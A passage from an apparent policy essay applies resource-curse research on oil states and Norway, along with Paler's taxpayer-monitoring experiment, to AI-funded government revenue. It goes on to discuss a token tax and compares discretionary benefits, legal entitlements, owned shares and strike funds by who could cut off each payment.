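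Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that the effect may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenue helped them industrialize, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. According to Ross's review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), the claim that survives is the narrower one that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

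This is much weaker than a claim that oil destroys democracies. The reply by Andersen and Ross also implies that the effect depends on who gets the profits. If a country's citizens lost their jobs to a foreign company's AI models and the company kept the profits, their government would resemble an oil state of the 1950s. It would lose its old tax revenue and have no new revenue to replace it.

### Norway

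Norway is a counterexample, since it found oil and stayed one of the world's most democratic countries. Its government saved much of the revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen.

Norway also had a stable democracy, honest officials and an active press before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The energy economist Paul Stevens has suggested that Norway's success would be hard to repeat elsewhere (Norad's *Will good governance cure the resource curse*).

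Good institutions did not guarantee the outcome in Norway. Researchers quoted in NUPI's *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources* found that the country's early oil politics seemed to be heading toward corruption under the influence of powerful people in the security services. A study released by PESD, an energy research program at Stanford University, describes a few times when the government had to restrain excesses at its own oil company, Statoil. Norwegians also argued about the money, and *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) examines how discontent over oil wealth was related to trust in politicians.

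Norway is reassuring for rich democracies that expect large revenues from AI, but a poor test of what happens when a state stops needing its people. Drago and Laine list it among states that get most of their income from resources, yet by their own figure oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue. Most Norwegians work, and the government depends on them for much of the rest of its revenue.

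Norway may come to rely less on taxes. Its treasury drew ten times as much from the country's sovereign wealth fund in 2025 as in 2008, though the 2025 withdrawal was a smaller share of the fund's value. According to The Economist (2026), the government could cut taxes while spending more if returns stay above 6 percent a year after inflation, but it would be complacent to count on such returns. If Norway did cut taxes sharply, researchers could see whether officials became less responsive in a country otherwise in good order.

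### Whether taxpayers watch the government more closely

Taxes may matter because of how they make citizens feel, as well as because the government needs revenue. People who pay tax on their wages may want to know how the government spends the money, while people who receive a share of a windfall may be glad of whatever they get.

Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested whether people hold a government to account more when their attention is on its tax revenue than when it is on windfalls. In a field experiment with about 1,900 people in a district of Java, Indonesia, an information campaign drew some people's attention to the taxes that fund local government and others' to windfall revenue. People who heard about taxes were more willing to monitor the government and act against the incumbent. But when Paler also told people how the government spent its money, the windfall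 group cared about misuse roughly as much as the tax group.

This is fairly good news for people who expect to live on AI revenue. If they watch the government less closely mainly because they know less about what it does with the money, publishing clear accounts would help. Citizens could even ask an AI system to check the accounts. But the experiment only changed what people were thinking about for a short time, so it cannot show how they would behave after twenty years without paying income tax. Being willing to complain also gives people no leverage if nobody has to listen.

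### Where AI revenue differs from oil revenue

An AI company's assets are mostly software, which is easier to move abroad than an oil field. The company can transfer them to a subsidiary in a low-tax country such as Ireland and shift its profits there, and Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals already avoid tax this way. A basic income funded by taxing capital would have the same problem. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that it would probably require international coordination, because owners would otherwise have a reason to move their capital abroad.

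A ruler with an oil field has power over the companies that pump it. A government that got half its revenue from three AI companies able to move abroad might instead have to please them. Citizens' incomes would then depend on a bargain they had no part in. If one of the companies asked for weaker oversight, the government's refusal could reduce everyone's payments.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to make this harder. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and companies charge by the token. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of tokens sold. The government of the customer's country would collect it, wherever the data center was, so a company could avoid the tax only by giving up its customers there.

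Companies could avoid a token tax by misreporting how many tokens they used, and Irwin and colleagues admit that reliable outside checks don't exist yet. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers has no token bill to tax. The United States has threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed American digital companies, and it could do so again. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that countries act in groups.

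A token tax on AI services would raise money but do little to make the state depend on its people. If someone receives $2,000 a month from the government and spends $300 of it on AI services, a 10 percent tax returns $30 to the government. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, so a payroll company that rented AI to replace its 500 clerks would not pay the tax. They want it passed soon, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens' welfare.

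The other major difference is that most oil autocracies never had strong courts or competitive elections to lose, while a democracy whose revenue shifted to AI would begin with both. Its voters could set the rules for the new revenue while they still paid most of the old taxes. Masi and Ricciuti's findings make this a serious reason for optimism. But even the richest oil states have needed people to work as police, soldiers and clerks. If AI replaced those workers too, the experience of oil states could understate the danger.

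### Who can stop the payment

Proposals to share AI income differ in who could cut a person off, and how easily.

| Form of payment | Who could stop it | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary benefit | An official or minister | A decision about one person |
| Legal entitlement | A legislative majority | A new law, which courts can review |
| Owned share of capital | The state, or the company's managers | Confiscation, a special tax or a cut in dividends |
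| Strike fund | The union, or a state that freezes its accounts | A vote of members, or force |

The governor's pension is discretionary, so Ruth could lose it without anyone else noticing, and she might never learn whether she lost it because she attended the rally or because of a mistake in her file. An entitlement protects her much better, because a government that wanted to punish her would have to break the law or change it for everyone.

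A legal right to a payment protects a recipient less well against a government that wants to cut everyone's payment than against one that singles her out. Finland's basic income was set down in law, but support within the governing coalition fell soon after it started, and the government let it end after two years. In the United States, Congress can pass taxes with a simple majority, which Faivre and Cen (2026) count as an advantage in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. A later Congress could cut the payments those taxes fund in the same way. Inflation also reduces the value of a payment that the government leaves unchanged. At 3 percent inflation, $1,000 a month would buy only what $744 buys today after ten years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* discusses tying a basic income to total output or capital, which would prevent this.

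Several current plans for sharing ownership of AI companies would give the shares to the government rather than to individual citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, as Faivre and Cen describe it, would tax large AI companies once, in stock, and put the stock in a public fund. A citizen's claim on that fund would be only as strong as the law that set it up. If she held the shares herself, the government could not stop her income by changing a budget, though she might have to sell them the first time she ran short of money.

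People also can't easily protect themselves by investing in advance. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) points out that much of the capital that will displace workers does not exist yet and will belong to future innovators. A claims examiner who bought shares in today's AI companies could still lose her job to a company founded in 2030. Government transfers could fill this gap, and the paper argues that very fast growth might make them affordable even if taxes did considerable damage to the economy. But relying on transfers would leave people dependent on the government.

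A strike fund is smaller and lasts weeks instead of years, but it is the only one of the four that people set up to fight whoever pays them. If a basic income covered half of what the payroll company's 500 clerks needed to live on, their strike fund would last 120 working days instead of 60, and their strike could cost the company $12 million instead of $6 million. The strike fund would last longer only if the basic income continued during a strike. Most American states do not pay unemployment benefits to strikers.

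A basic income could give the clerks more leverage in this way only before they lost their jobs, while they still had work to withhold.
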